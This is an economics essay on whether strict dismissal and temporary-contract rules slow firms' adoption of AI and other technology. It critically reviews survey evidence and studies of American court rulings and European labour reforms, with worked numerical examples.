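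The steeper rise with firm size could also partly reflect how a probit model produces percentages. In Ireland, 17.2% of small firms and 57.7% of large ones used AI in 2025. Suppose stricter rules lowered the number inside Φ by 0.3 for every firm. The rate would fall by less than 7 points for small firms, to 10.6%, and by almost 12 points for large ones, to 45.8%. A wider gap between countries among large firms therefore doesn't by itself show that dismissal costs matter more to them.

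The official figures for 2026 don't clearly show the same pattern either. Finland's rate of AI use is 36.5 percentage points higher than Latvia's among all firms, but only about 20 points higher among large ones. The comparison is rough because the Finnish figure for large firms includes those with as few as 100 employees, and two countries can't represent all those with loose or strict dismissal rules.

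Even if the pattern is real, its importance for the whole economy is unclear. Canton points out that established medium-sized and large firms provide most jobs and output, so start-ups eager to use AI can't raise national productivity much by themselves. The result could be a few technological leaders and many laggards. But if large firms continue to use AI far more than small ones even in strict countries, many of the laggards will be small firms that these rules affect least.

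### Is dismissal law the reason?

Canton's main evidence that restructuring costs matter is that the link between strict dismissal rules and adoption varies by technology. The link is strong for AI, which often changes who does what, but weak or absent for cloud computing and the Internet of Things (connected devices), which firms can usually add without reorganising their staff.

The results for digital security are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Better protection against hackers rarely makes a team redundant, yet the link between digital security and strict dismissal rules is slightly stronger than the link for AI. If restructuring costs caused the AI result, the link for digital security should be closer to the one for cloud computing.

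Firms in countries with strict dismissal rules may invest less in digital technology in general, for reasons that have little to do with those rules. The weak result for cloud computing could be an exception that partly reflects the technology's age, since differences between countries tend to shrink as a technology becomes nearly universal. In Finland, for example, 85% of firms used cloud services in 2026.

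The gap in AI use between Finland and Latvia is consistent with a general difference in digital investment. In 2026, 50.1% of firms in Latvia paid for cloud services, about 35 percentage points below the share that used them in Finland. The gap in AI use was almost the same size.

Labour institutions could also affect the adoption of security software even when no one is dismissed. German works councils, for example, have a say over monitoring systems, which could extend to security software that records what people do on their computers. If similar rights are common in countries with strict collective dismissal rules, they could slow the adoption of both AI and digital security. In that case, making dismissal cheaper would do little to speed up either.

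As in the robot study, the law differs only between countries, so the 12,096 firms provide at most a few dozen independent observations of it. The multilevel model's uncertainty estimates account for this, but such models normally assume that unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to strictness. The controls Canton lists, such as firm size and exports, would not fully remove the influence of other national differences, such as weaker management.

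### What counts as using AI

Most surveys count a firm as an AI user if its staff occasionally ask a chatbot to draft an email. This puts it in the same category as an insurer that has automated half its claims, although only the insurer has to decide what to do with people whose work has disappeared.

Much AI use seems closer to the chatbot case. In an October 2026 Eurobarometer, 42% of small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps (the next size up) used AI or algorithmic management, which is software that helps managers organise work. But most users described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). In Finland, 55% of firms used AI, but only 27% had written guidelines or procedures for using it, according to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita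 käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026). The statistics office treats such documents as a sign of how mature a firm's AI use is.

The size of Canton's result is somewhat surprising. A firm can try a chatbot without restructuring, so restructuring costs should have little effect on whether it uses any AI. They should matter more for how much it expands that use later.

### Comparing industries within countries

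Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between any use of AI and more extensive use. They combined Eurostat's surveys for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, covering 24 industries in 15 EU countries. For each industry, they measured the share of firms with no AI, the share using at least three of seven AI technologies, and a composite of how many firms used each technology. In the average industry, the share using at least three rose from about 3% in 2021 to about 15% in 2025.

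In 2025, more than 20% of firms used at least three technologies in Sweden, Belgium, Denmark and Finland, compared with less than 10% in Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Italy and France. Belgium is another exception to the pattern of lower adoption under stricter dismissal rules, since its 1998 "Renault law" requires employers to inform and consult staff at length before a collective dismissal.

Cette and colleagues measured employment protection with the OECD index, including its rules on temporary contracts. They multiplied each country's score by the job turnover of each industry in the United States:

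exposure to EPL = country's OECD score × industry's job turnover in the United States

Dismissal rules should matter most in industries where firms would often hire and dismiss people if the law let them. American turnover is a useful guide to which industries these are because American law restricts dismissals so little. The test is whether high-turnover industries lag further behind low-turnover ones in AI use in strict countries than in flexible ones. Like the comparison of industries in the robot study, this rules out a country's generally low digital investment as the cause, but it can't measure the law's effect on the country's overall AI use.

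The table shows the estimates for 2021–2025. Each number is the change in AI use, in standard deviations, when the driver rises by one standard deviation.

| Driver | No AI | Composite of AI use | At least three technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to strict EPL | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.49 | −0.54 |
| Computer training and specialists | −0.27 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Organisational capital | −0.08 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
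| Obstacles that firms report | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Regulation of key suppliers | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Support for innovation | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Share of workers aged 25–49 | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Strict dismissal rules have a strong negative link with extensive AI use in high-turnover industries, but no statistically significant link with whether firms use AI at all. Restructuring costs explain this more easily than they explain Canton's result, because a firm can start with a few tools and face those costs only when it wants to change how people work. However, the estimate for "no AI" has the expected sign and is too imprecise to rule out an effect on first use. In the 2025 data alone, the link with extensive use was larger, at −0.70, but less certain.

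The result held when Cette and colleagues replaced job turnover with the rate at which jobs ended or with labour's share of output, and when they dropped countries or industries one at a time. They measured job turnover in 2018, before most firms adopted AI, so AI itself is unlikely to have changed this measure.

High-turnover industries differ from low-turnover ones in many other ways, which probably weakens the EPL result. When Cette and colleagues split their data by job turnover for a different test, they essentially separated services from manufacturing. The EPL result may therefore partly mean that strict countries lag further behind in services. Dismissal law could be the reason, but so could anything else that holds back service firms there, such as small average size or weak competition. Cette and colleagues account for some of these differences, including regulation of important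 suppliers, but can't account for all of them.

Using at least three technologies is also an imperfect measure of deep use. Eurostat counts text analysis, speech recognition and text generation separately, although a single chatbot can do all three. A firm with one chatbot subscription could therefore meet the threshold without having changed anyone's job.

### How dismissal law compares with other causes

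Cette and colleagues say employment protection affects adoption more than the other policies they studied. Its coefficient for extensive use is nearly three times as large as those for training and organisational capital, but this comparison is misleading because the measure of exposure to employment protection varies mostly with how strict each country is and how much turnover each industry has, and the analysis removes both kinds of variation before estimating the effect.

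In an invented example, two countries have EPL scores of 2 and 3, and two industries have turnover of 10% and 20%. Multiplying each score by each turnover rate gives exposures of 20, 30, 40 and 60. After removing the average differences between countries and between industries, only about a sixth of the original spread remains. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure is therefore much larger than the differences the analysis compares. The training measure varies between industries within each country for many more reasons, so a typical difference in training could matter at least as much as a typical difference in exposure to EPL.

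The evidence on skills and organisation is also more consistent, because both are significantly linked to first use and to extensive use. Organisational capital mostly reflects investment in management, and its estimated effect on extensive use rose to 0.47 in 2025. AI use also varies with these factors among firms under the same law. In Denmark, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues found in *Who Adopts AI?* that AI use was strongly related to a firm's size, its digital infrastructure and the education of its workforce.

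Firms' stated reasons for not using AI changed over time. Between 2021 and 2024, concerns about privacy, ethics and legal uncertainty were most clearly linked to low extensive use. By 2025, the main obstacles were a lack of expertise or suitable data, incompatible systems, and doubts that AI would be useful. On average, nearly a fifth of firms reported these obstacles, while only about 4% thought AI cost too much.

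None of the eight reasons on Eurostat's list for not using AI concerns dismissals or reorganising staff. A firm that avoids AI because it could not afford severance would have to choose a vaguer answer, such as excessive cost. The survey therefore can't show whether managers see dismissal law as an obstacle. But few firms cite cost, so severance is unlikely to be a common reason for using no AI at all.

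Regulation outside the labour market matters too. Industries used somewhat less AI if they relied heavily on suppliers in sectors where regulation limits competition, such as energy, communications and business services. Strict regulation of digital markets was also linked to much lower AI use, but Cette and colleagues treat that result as tentative because countries differed little on this measure.

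Workforce age had a smaller effect. AI use was higher in industries with many workers aged 25 to 49, and lower in those with many workers under 25 or, less clearly, over 50. The pattern was weaker in industries where AI can help with many tasks. Cette and colleagues suggest that AI helps inexperienced workers most, which reduces the advantage of employing experienced ones.

### The missing effect of training

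These estimates can't fully test the earlier argument that new technology depends on skills that job security helps to build. TUAC makes a similar argument about technologies that rely on experience and tacit knowledge. It adds that less secure workers look for other jobs more actively, which raises firms' recruitment and training costs.

Cette and colleagues' finding that training matters supports part of this argument, and they acknowledge that job protection can encourage firms to invest in training. But their estimate for employment protection compares industries with the same level of computer training and organisational capital. If strict rules lead firms to train people more, the benefit appears in the estimate for training instead of the one for employment protection. Canton's estimates have a similar limitation because they hold constant how easily firms can find skilled staff.

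Strict protection may therefore hold back AI use less than either study suggests. The comparison between industries is even easier to reconcile with the unions' view, because it shows only that strict countries lag further behind in high-turnover industries than in those where people tend to stay for many years. In the latter, the same laws could have no effect on AI use, or even increase it.

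## What happened to technology when the law changed

Surveys can't separate Denmark's light dismissal rules from everything else that makes Denmark different from Italy. Following the same place before and after a change in the law removes fixed differences of this kind. To allow for things that change everywhere, such as cheaper computers, economists subtract what happened over the same years in places that kept their old law:

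effect = (after − before, where the law changed) − (after − before, where it did not)

Suppose firms in one state file 10 patents a year before a court ruling and 13 afterwards, while firms in other states go from 8 to 10. The estimated effect of the ruling is 3 − 2, or one patent a year.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new law. A local boom in the same years would distort the result, as would loosening the rules because firms are struggling. Firms may also react before the law takes effect. Researchers can check whether the groups were already on different trends before the law changed, but they can't rule out that something else affected one group afterwards.

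The best-studied changes happened between the 1970s and 2015, before most firms had any AI. They therefore concern machinery, patents and new products.

### American courts limit dismissal at will

American employers could long dismiss people for any reason or none, a rule known as employment at will. Between 1972 and 1992, courts in most states made exceptions to it. More than 40 states came to protect workers fired for acting in the public interest, such as by serving on a jury. A similar number began to enforce implied promises of job security, such as those in a staff handbook. Only 13 states adopted the good-faith exception, which forbids dismissal in bad faith. Some courts at first seemed to read it as forbidding any dismissal without good cause.

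The timing of these rulings depended on which cases reached a state's top court and which judges sat there, as Autor, Kerr and Kugler explain in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007). The rulings are better evidence than most reforms because judges deciding one worker's case were probably not responding to trends in technology. But courts in many states ruled within a few years of each other, so some employers may have expected a ruling.

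The good-faith exception could be expensive for employers. *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2012) cites a study of Californian wrongful-discharge trials from 1980 to 1986. Workers won 68% of them and received $650,000 on average, about 18 times their average yearly salary. Articles for personnel managers exaggerated the danger. In 1988 California's Supreme Court narrowed the exception and limited damages. Courts now mostly apply it when an employer fires someone to avoid paying a promised benefit, such as a sales commission. The rulings that adopted the exception therefore raised expected firing costs most in their first few years.

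### Fewer new factories, more machinery

Autor and colleagues compared states with and without each exception from 1976 to 1999. They used records of nearly 4 million workplaces, plus detailed data on about 5,700 large factories that operated throughout the period. Their estimates have roughly this form:

outcome = b × (good-faith exception in force the year before) + other exceptions + state or factory effect + industry and year effects

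The table shows b for manufacturing, from versions that also let each state follow its own trend. The first two rows cover all factories, and the other rows cover only the large factories.

| Outcome | Change after the good-faith exception |
|---|---|
| Yearly swings in employment | 10–12% smaller |
| New factories opened | 7% fewer |
| Investment | 7% higher |
| Capital per worker | 5% higher |
| Output per worker | 4–5% higher |
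| Total factor productivity | 1.4% lower |

Employers seem to have responded to costlier dismissal by buying equipment. This raised output per worker, but total factor productivity, which is output relative to what a factory would normally get from its workers, machinery and buildings, fell slightly, perhaps because factories kept people they would otherwise have let go. The other two exceptions had no clear effect on investment or productivity.

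Several of these results are fragile. The version with state trends shows capital per worker falling by about 2% if it doesn't adjust for fixed differences between factories. Investment was already unusually low before the rulings, so part of the later rise may be a recovery. Manufacturing employment also grew by about 8% after the rulings, an unlikely effect of a law that makes staff more expensive. *The Costs of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, which examined the same rulings, found no robust effect of the good-faith exception on employment. California and Arizona probably boomed in the late 1980s for other reasons, and a boom would have raised investment too. Autor and colleagues call their findings "suggestive but inconclusive".

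Employment fluctuated less after a ruling, but this effect peaked at about three years and had disappeared by the sixth. A lasting rise in firing costs might have had a longer effect.

### More patents, but of which kind?

Acharya and colleagues used the same rulings to argue that job protection encourages invention. Without it, an employer can wait until a project succeeds and then threaten to fire the person behind it to keep more of the profit. Their example is a 2010 lawsuit by two video-game developers whom Activision had fired weeks before their royalties were due. Activision replied that the two had threatened to halt production of the game to gain more control.

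In a simplified version of their model, an employee chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs the employee e²/2, and success brings them a reward B, also between 0 and 1. Their expected gain is

B × e − e²/2

which is largest when e = B. If the employee expects to lose half the reward through a threat of dismissal, they put in half the effort and the project is half as likely to succeed. The good-faith exception makes the threat less credible.

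Acharya and colleagues found that firms in states with the exception obtained 12.2% more patents a year, and that citations to their patents rose by 18.8%. The effect began two years after a ruling and appeared only in industries that innovate a lot. It remained when they left out California and Massachusetts, which together accounted for about a fifth of American patents. *Labor Laws and Innovation* (2010), the same economists' earlier study of changes in countries' laws, reached a similar conclusion.

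A different explanation is that firms wanted to reduce their need for workers. In *Shielding Firm Value*, Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2019) tested this by analysing patent claims, the numbered statements of what a patent covers. They used the text to separate claims for new production methods, or process innovation, from all others. After a state adopted the good-faith exception, process innovation by firms based there rose by 6.1% to 8.9%, while other innovation hardly changed. The increase took four years to become significant and was larger in industries where labour made up a greater share of costs.

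If Bena and colleagues are right that only process innovation rose, by 6.1% to 8.9%, then total innovation rose by only about 1% to 3%, because processes made up 19.5% of patented innovation in 1975 and 32.2% in 1997. This is far below the 12.2% increase that Acharya and colleagues found. The two studies differ in their samples and in what they count, but the gap suggests that the effect on total innovation is much less certain than either estimate alone implies.

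Bena and colleagues also have evidence that inventors working harder was not the only cause. Employees are usually covered by the law of the state where they work, yet process innovation rose even in firms whose main inventors mostly worked in other states. Acharya and colleagues had rejected the labour-saving explanation because research spending didn't rise. But a firm can move engineers from products to processes without spending more, so flat spending doesn't rule out that explanation.

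Process patents are an imperfect measure of labour saving. One of Bena and colleagues' examples is Ford's method for controlling the temperature inside a car, which benefits the driver but saves no work in the factory. The problem would probably be worse for AI, since software patents often claim a "method" whatever the software is for.

Firms also differed in how they coped with the rulings. Those with a strong record of innovation cut employment, used more capital per worker, and kept their profits and market value. Weaker innovators made no significant adjustment and did much worse. On this evidence, the firms that automate in response to firing costs are established companies with good engineers. Bena and colleagues warn that job protection could therefore speed up automation and permanently displace some of the workers it is meant to help.

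The effect on new firms is disputed. Autor and colleagues found fewer new factories after the good-faith exception, whereas Acharya and colleagues found that start-ups opened 12.4% more new workplaces and created 8.4% more jobs in them. Both could be right, because the first result covers only manufacturing and includes factories that existing companies open. A start-up in software or services needs less equipment and fewer staff than a factory, and its founders may be former employees with an idea their old firm didn't want. But both studies rely on a small number of states, and at least one of the results could reflect a regional boom.

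### Five European countries loosen temporary contracts

*Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) uses European surveys in which firms with at least ten employees report whether they have recently introduced a new product or process. An innovation counts if it is new to the firm, even if another company developed it, so buying automation equipment or new software can qualify. Patents cover only a small part of how firms change their technology, since only about 8% of innovative firms in the survey data had patented anything.

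Manera and Uccioli compared manufacturing in 18 countries between 2000 and 2016. In Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden, reforms lowered the OECD's index of how strictly temporary contracts are regulated by more than 20% in a single year. The other 13 countries served as the comparison. The reforms let firms use fixed-term contracts for longer or for more purposes, but did not make it cheaper to dismiss permanent staff.

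The estimates follow each country over time:

outcome = country effect + year effect + κ(e) × (1 if the country reformed e years ago, otherwise 0)

Because each survey covers several years, κ(7) measures the effect five to seven years after a reform. The changes appeared only around then.

| Among innovative manufacturing firms | Before the reforms | Long-run change |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new product | 67% | +10 points |
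| Introduced only new processes | about 28% | −10 points |
| Process innovators for each product innovator | 1.03 | −0.25 |

The two ten-point changes are largely the same finding, because an innovative firm without a new product usually has only new processes. The share of all firms that innovated hardly changed, and neither did the share with any new process. Firms that had previously improved only their production methods therefore seem to have added new products without giving up new processes.

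Manera and Uccioli interpret the shift as a move away from cutting labour costs. In the surveys, 80% of innovators who rated lower labour costs as a highly important goal had a new process, compared with 48% of those who considered it irrelevant. The difference supports their reading, though many new processes serve other purposes, such as making a new product.

Their model explains why temporary staff would matter. A firm chooses its permanent workforce in advance and uses temporary workers when demand is high. Leaving out prices, its output is

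A × (b × permanent staff + temporary staff)

A product innovation raises A, which scales the output of all workers, and a process innovation raises b, the productivity of permanent staff. Suppose a factory has 40 permanent workers and b is 1.2. Without temporary staff, raising either A or b by 10% adds 4.8 units of output. With 20 temporary workers, raising b still adds 4.8 units, but raising A adds 6.8. Access to temporary workers therefore makes product innovation more profitable, while a firm that can't hire them has more reason to make its permanent staff more productive.

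Five reforms are a small sample, but when Manera and Uccioli reassigned them at random across countries and years, they found an effect as strong as the one estimated for the actual reforms only 1.6% of the time. They also found that movement between industries within manufacturing explains little of the shift. Timing is a bigger concern, because the German and Italian reforms date from the early 2000s and most of their long-run effects fall in the years of the financial crisis and its aftermath. If the crisis affected innovation differently in the reforming countries than elsewhere, the estimates would include that difference.

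The effect was strongest in firms with 10 to 49 employees and weakened as firms got larger. It was clear only where the rules had been strict and the reform was large. Manera and Uccioli found no significant effect in countries that had loosened protection for permanent staff. Those reforms were smaller, so this result doesn't show that permanent contracts are unimportant. Still, the ten-point shift is evidence about giving firms a cheap way to avoid firing costs, not about lowering those costs.

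Manera and Uccioli report that García-Vega, Kneller and Stiebale (2019), in *Labor market reform and innovation*, found an increase in product-related inventions about three years after Spain loosened its labour laws. Studies using patents and surveys, covering both stricter and looser laws, all suggest that job protection shifts effort from products to production methods. In the European surveys, this shift happened without any change in how many firms innovated.

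### Productivity after Italy's reforms

Some of Italy's dismissal rules change at 15 employees. When a reform affects only firms on one side of that threshold, economists can compare them with Italian firms on the other side in the same years.

In 1990 Italy raised the cost of unfair dismissal for firms below the threshold. Kugler and Pica, in *Effects of Employment Protection on Worker and Job Flows*, found that hiring and departures at these firms then fell relative to larger firms. According to LSE Business Review's *The unintended consequences of an Italian labour protection law* (2016), small firms facing higher dismissal costs increased their capital stock but became less productive. Autor and colleagues found the same combination in American factories.

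The 2015 reform, part of a package called the Jobs Act, by contrast weakened job protection. In firms with more than 15 employees, newly hired workers lost the right to get their job back after an unjust dismissal and instead received compensation that rose with their length of service. In *Job protection deregulation, productivity and the distribution of income in Italy*, a study for the OECD, Ciminelli and Franco (2025) compared these firms with smaller ones. Total factor productivity was 1% higher on average in each of the following five years. Output per worker rose slightly more, partly because firms used more capital per worker.

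According to the study's wording, productivity was on average about 1% higher than it would otherwise have been. TUAC describes the result as an increase of 1% per year over five years, which could wrongly suggest that firms ended up about 5% more productive.

The same study found that labour's share of value added (what firms produce minus what they buy in) fell gradually, by 0.7 percentage points after five years. TUAC concludes that employers received the gains, not workers. If labour's share started at 60%, a fall to 59.3% would cut labour's part of each euro by about 1.2%, roughly cancelling a rise of just over 1% in output per worker. Average pay would then have stayed about the same while owners took nearly all the gain. This supports TUAC's conclusion but doesn't imply that pay fell.

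Because the 2015 reform covered only new recruits, it did not make it cheaper to replace long-serving staff with machines. The extra productivity probably came from hiring, moving people between jobs or how new workers behaved. The package also included relief on social security contributions, so the comparison is reliable only if this relief helped large and small firms equally. *Employment Effects of the Italian Jobs Act* (Zeli and Nascia, 2025) found no significant effect on employment from either the relief or the new dismissal rules.

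Looser rules on temporary contracts had a less favourable result in Italy. *Heterogeneous Responses of Productivity to Labor Market Reforms* (Del Prato and Zacchia, 2023) found that the country's 2001 reform, one of the five in Manera and Uccioli's comparison, lowered total factor productivity among the least productive manufacturers. One possible reason is that flexible, cheaper labour lets weak firms carry on without improving.

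| Change in the law | Capital | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US good-faith exception (stricter) | Probably higher | Lower, but uncertain |
| Italy 1990, small firms (stricter) | Higher | Lower |
| Italy 2001, temporary contracts (looser) | – | Lower among the weakest manufacturers |
| Italy 2015, new staff in larger firms (looser) | Higher per worker | 1% higher |

Across all three changes to dismissal law, stricter rules appear to lower productivity and looser ones to raise it, though the effects are small. The reform of temporary contracts, which left permanent staff as costly to dismiss as before, does not fit this pattern. Unions that object to "deregulation" and economists who favour it may therefore both have good evidence about different laws.

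Capital rose in the United States and in small Italian firms after dismissal became harder, but it also rose in larger Italian firms after dismissal became easier. Two opposing effects that Traverso and colleagues described for robots could explain this. Stronger protection gives firms more reason to replace workers, but it also makes investment riskier. The first effect may have been stronger in the United States and in small Italian firms, while weaker protection may have made investment safer for larger Italian firms. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

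### What carries over to AI

The long delays in these studies may not apply to AI. Patents took two to four years to respond to changes in the law, and the mix of innovations in Europe took at least five. Manera and Uccioli give several reasons for the delay, including the time needed to invent something and then bring it into use. A firm that rents an existing AI system skips most of that wait. But it still has to change its workforce, and where dismissal is expensive, the speed of that change depends on how quickly people leave.

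In the American data, only companies that were good at inventing new methods could adapt to higher firing costs. AI suppliers now sell some of these methods ready-made, which could help less inventive firms catch up. But a firm still has to redesign its work around the system, and the companies that do this well may be largely the same ones that used to develop their own processes.

AI also blurs the line between processes and products. An insurer can use the same language model to settle claims with fewer people and to offer customers a new night-time advice service. Employment protection might influence what the insurer does with the model more than whether it adopts one. This would fit Cette and colleagues' finding that strict rules had a clear negative link with extensive AI use, but not with whether firms used AI at all. A survey that only counts AI users would miss this shift, so statisticians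 would have to ask whether firms use AI mainly to save labour or to sell something new.

Where employment protection is strict, renting AI by the month is less risky than buying a robot. The firm can cancel the subscription, which limits hold-up, and it can use less AI when demand falls, even if it can't cut staff. Strict rules still give firms a reason to use technology instead of hiring, so they could favour rented AI more than they favoured robots. However, cancelling doesn't recover the money a firm spends on preparing data and connecting the AI to its other systems.

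An AI system that a firm can rent for one busy month is more like a temporary worker than a machine. In Manera and Uccioli's model, if AI could do the work, the factory without access to 20 temporary workers could rent AI with the same capacity. Raising A by 10% would then add 6.8 units again, making new products as attractive as they are under loose rules. Strict limits on temporary contracts would increase demand for AI but no longer push the firm towards process innovation. This holds only if the AI can complete tasks largely on its own. If permanent employees have to check everything it produces, it mainly raises their productivity, and the firm can't expand much further without hiring.

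## Temporary staff, contractors and work moved abroad

Long before they could use AI, firms could avoid adding protected staff by hiring temporary workers, buying the work from a contractor or moving it abroad. The evidence on these alternatives comes from a recession, American court rulings, patents and factory equipment. None of it measures AI directly, so predictions about AI rely on how firms behaved in earlier conditions for all three.

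### Temporary workers in France and Spain after 2008

*Two-Tier Labour Markets in the Great Recession* (Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues, 2012) compares France and Spain, which both had dual labour markets. Unemployment was around 8% in both countries just before the financial crisis, then rose to 10% in France and 23% in Spain.

The OECD index gave France and Spain almost the same overall score, 3.0 and 3.1. The important difference was the gap between permanent and temporary contracts. Spanish employers owed 20 days' pay per year of service for an economic dismissal and 45 days for an unfair one (Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues, 2010, the working-paper version). They lost about three out of four court cases, so many declared the dismissal unfair at once and paid the 45 days. When a temporary contract ended, they owed 8 days' pay per year of service or nothing. French law allowed temporary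 contracts in only nine situations, whereas the Spanish authorities hardly checked whether an employer's reason was genuine. Nearly a third of Spanish employees had temporary contracts, compared with just under 15% in France.

Job losses in Spain and France during the deep recession of the late 2000s were concentrated among temporary workers. Between the end of 2007 and the end of 2009, Spain lost 1.33 million jobs overall but 1.38 million temporary ones, and France lost 277,000 overall but 324,000 temporary ones. Other employment therefore grew slightly in both countries, although some of the temporary jobs may have become permanent.

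In Bentolila and colleagues' model, when a temporary contract ends, the firm must either make the worker permanent or let them go. For example, a claims handler might cost an insurer 60,000 euros a year and bring in 59,000. The insurer would keep a permanent handler, because dismissal would cost more than the small loss, but would let a temporary handler's contract end. Higher firing costs widen the range of productivity in which firms keep permanent workers but let temporary ones go. Firms then make fewer temporary jobs permanent and fill the same position with a series of short contracts. Once the gap in firing costs between permanent and temporary staff is large enough, further protection for permanent staff raises unemployment.

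Bentolila and colleagues simulated how Spain would have fared in the crisis under French rules. They left out severance and counted only the costs that go to neither the firm nor the worker. These came to about four months' wages in France and six in Spain. The table shows the simulated rise in Spanish unemployment, in percentage points.

| Rules in Spain | Firing costs and benefits tied to pre-crisis wages | Firing costs and benefits tied to current wages |
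|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| French firing costs only | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| French firing costs and French share of temporary hires | 4.1 | 5.9 |

The headline estimate, that French rules would have avoided about 45% of the rise, comes from the first column. The second column implies about 20%. Bentolila and colleagues prefer the first because the second predicts falling real wages, but Spanish real wages rose.

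Even the first column may overstate the law's effect. Construction relied heavily on temporary workers, and its employment in Spain fell by almost 20% a year. The industry's size is one of the main reasons temporary contracts made up 91% of new hires in the Spanish version of the model, compared with 85% in the French one. Giving Spain the French share therefore removes part of the building boom as well as a legal difference. French firing costs alone would have prevented only about a sixth of the rise.

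The comparison with recessions is still useful for predicting who loses work when a firm adopts AI. A recession reduces demand for many kinds of work at once, while AI reduces it for particular tasks. But a firm that automates work in one department can move protected employees to another and let temporary staff there go. For example, an insurer that automates claims could transfer its permanent claims handlers to customer service and end the contracts of temporary staff there.

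### What Spain's 2022 reform closed off

Spain restricted temporary hiring in March 2022. As Georgieff explains, the reform abolished the widely used contract for a specific work or service, cut the maximum length of the two kinds of training contract to one year for one and two years for the other, and required employers to justify more fully why a need was temporary.

The temporary share of employment then fell sharply, and firms appear to have replaced many temporary jobs with permanent ones instead of cutting employment. Georgieff reviews studies of the Spanish reform and of earlier restrictions in Portugal (2009) and Italy (2018). The studies generally found fewer temporary jobs, more permanent ones and little change in total employment. But some employers still break the rules. Temporary workers with few other prospects have little reason to go to court, and most union members are permanent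 staff.

Adrjan, Jessen and Victoria-Lanzon, in a 2026 study that Georgieff cites, found that Spain's reform restricting temporary contracts also increased the training firms provided. This makes sense because a firm gains more from training someone who will stay. Cette and colleagues found more AI use in industries with more computer training, so the restrictions could help firms use AI as a tool for their staff. This link is indirect, however, and the extra training may not have involved computers.

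The reform probably slows the use of AI to reduce staff. Suppose the insurer that wants to halve its team of forty claims handlers without dismissing anyone loses a tenth of its permanent staff each year. If ten of the forty are temporary, roughly the Spanish share before the reform, their contracts soon end and the other thirty shrink to twenty in about 3.8 years. If only six are temporary, roughly the share in 2024, the reduction takes about 5 years, and with no temporary staff it takes 6.6. The reform would therefore delay the full reduction by a little over a year, if the team resembles the national average and the insurer does not need its temporary staff elsewhere.

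Manera and Uccioli found that looser rules on temporary contracts shifted firms' innovation from processes towards products. Spain's tighter rules could therefore make its firms more interested in labour-saving AI but slower to realise the savings.

### American firms turn to agencies

A temporary-help agency employs workers and sends them to client firms. Between 1979 and 1995, the number of American agency workers on an average day rose from about 435,000 to 2.4 million, more than five times as fast as total employment. In *Outsourcing at Will*, Autor (2003) asked how much of this growth came from the court rulings that limited dismissal at will.

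The relevant rulings enforced implied promises of job security. In 1980, Michigan's Supreme Court held that a company's staff handbook amounted to a binding promise, even though the worker had not known about the handbook when hired. Courts elsewhere inferred promises from long service, promotions or even a pension scheme. Employers tried to protect themselves by changing their handbooks and asking staff to sign disclaimers, but courts in 15 states ruled that a signed disclaimer did not remove the worker's rights.

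Agency workers were a safer alternative because neither the agency nor the client suggests that the job will last. The good-faith and public-policy exceptions gave agencies no such advantage, because these exceptions forbid certain reasons for dismissal whoever the employer is.

Losing a case could be expensive. In a sample of Californian trials over implied promises, workers won 52% of cases, with median damages of $268,000 and an average of $586,000, in 1999 dollars. Across all unjust-dismissal cases, workers kept only 48% of the money that changed hands, and the rest was a tax in Garibaldi and Violante's sense. But fewer than 3% of suits reached a jury, so the typical suit probably cost much less.

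Autor compared all 50 states from 1979 to 1995:

log of agency employment = b × (implied-contract exception in force) + other exceptions + state and year effects + state trend

The main estimate of b was 0.137, or about 15% more agency employment after a ruling. Agency employment did not rise in the two years before a ruling, which suggests the ruling caused the increase rather than the reverse. From the fourth year onwards, the effect was about 22%. Giving larger states more weight reduced the main estimate to about 7%, so the average American worker probably saw a smaller change than the average state.

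Autor concludes that the rulings explain up to 20% of the industry's growth between 1973 and 1995. They added roughly 360,000 to 530,000 agency workers by 2000, or 9% to 14% of the total. Most of the growth therefore had other causes, and the industry kept growing rapidly after the last of these rulings.

Firms kept some jobs in-house instead of using agencies because those jobs depend on knowledge of the company that short-term workers seldom acquire. One manager in a study that Autor cites used temporary staff to describe products and take orders, but not to deal with dissatisfied customers. An insurer might similarly hand standard claims to an outside AI service and keep disputed ones for its own staff.

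Autor found no comparable growth in other business services. In computer and data-processing services, the closest to what an AI supplier provides, estimated growth was about 2% and far from statistically significant. Autor had expected this, since an ordinary contractor employs its own staff under the same dismissal law and so gains no advantage from the rulings.

Employment protection laws might give an AI supplier an advantage that an ordinary contractor lacks. An ordinary contractor that handles an insurer's claims needs many employees, so its price has to cover the risk of dismissing them. A supplier whose software does most of the work employs far fewer people per claim. The lack of growth in older business services is therefore a poor guide to how firms will respond when contractors sell work done by AI.

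### Rules that limit the contractor route

If an insurer outsources existing work to an AI supplier, the staff who do that work may have to move to the supplier too. Under EU law, when a business or part of one passes to a new employer and keeps its identity, its staff move with it on their existing terms. The transfer itself is not a valid reason to dismiss them, but the new employer can still do so for economic, technical or organisational reasons.

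If these rules apply, the supplier takes on the insurer's claims handlers along with the claims work. In the earlier example, AI costs 20,000 euros a year per job and dismissing a handler costs 155,000. Spreading the dismissal cost over five years at a 10% discount rate adds about 40,900 euros a year. The supplier would have to charge at least 60,900 euros a year per job, while the insurer pays 60,000 in salary for the same work, so neither side would gain from the deal.

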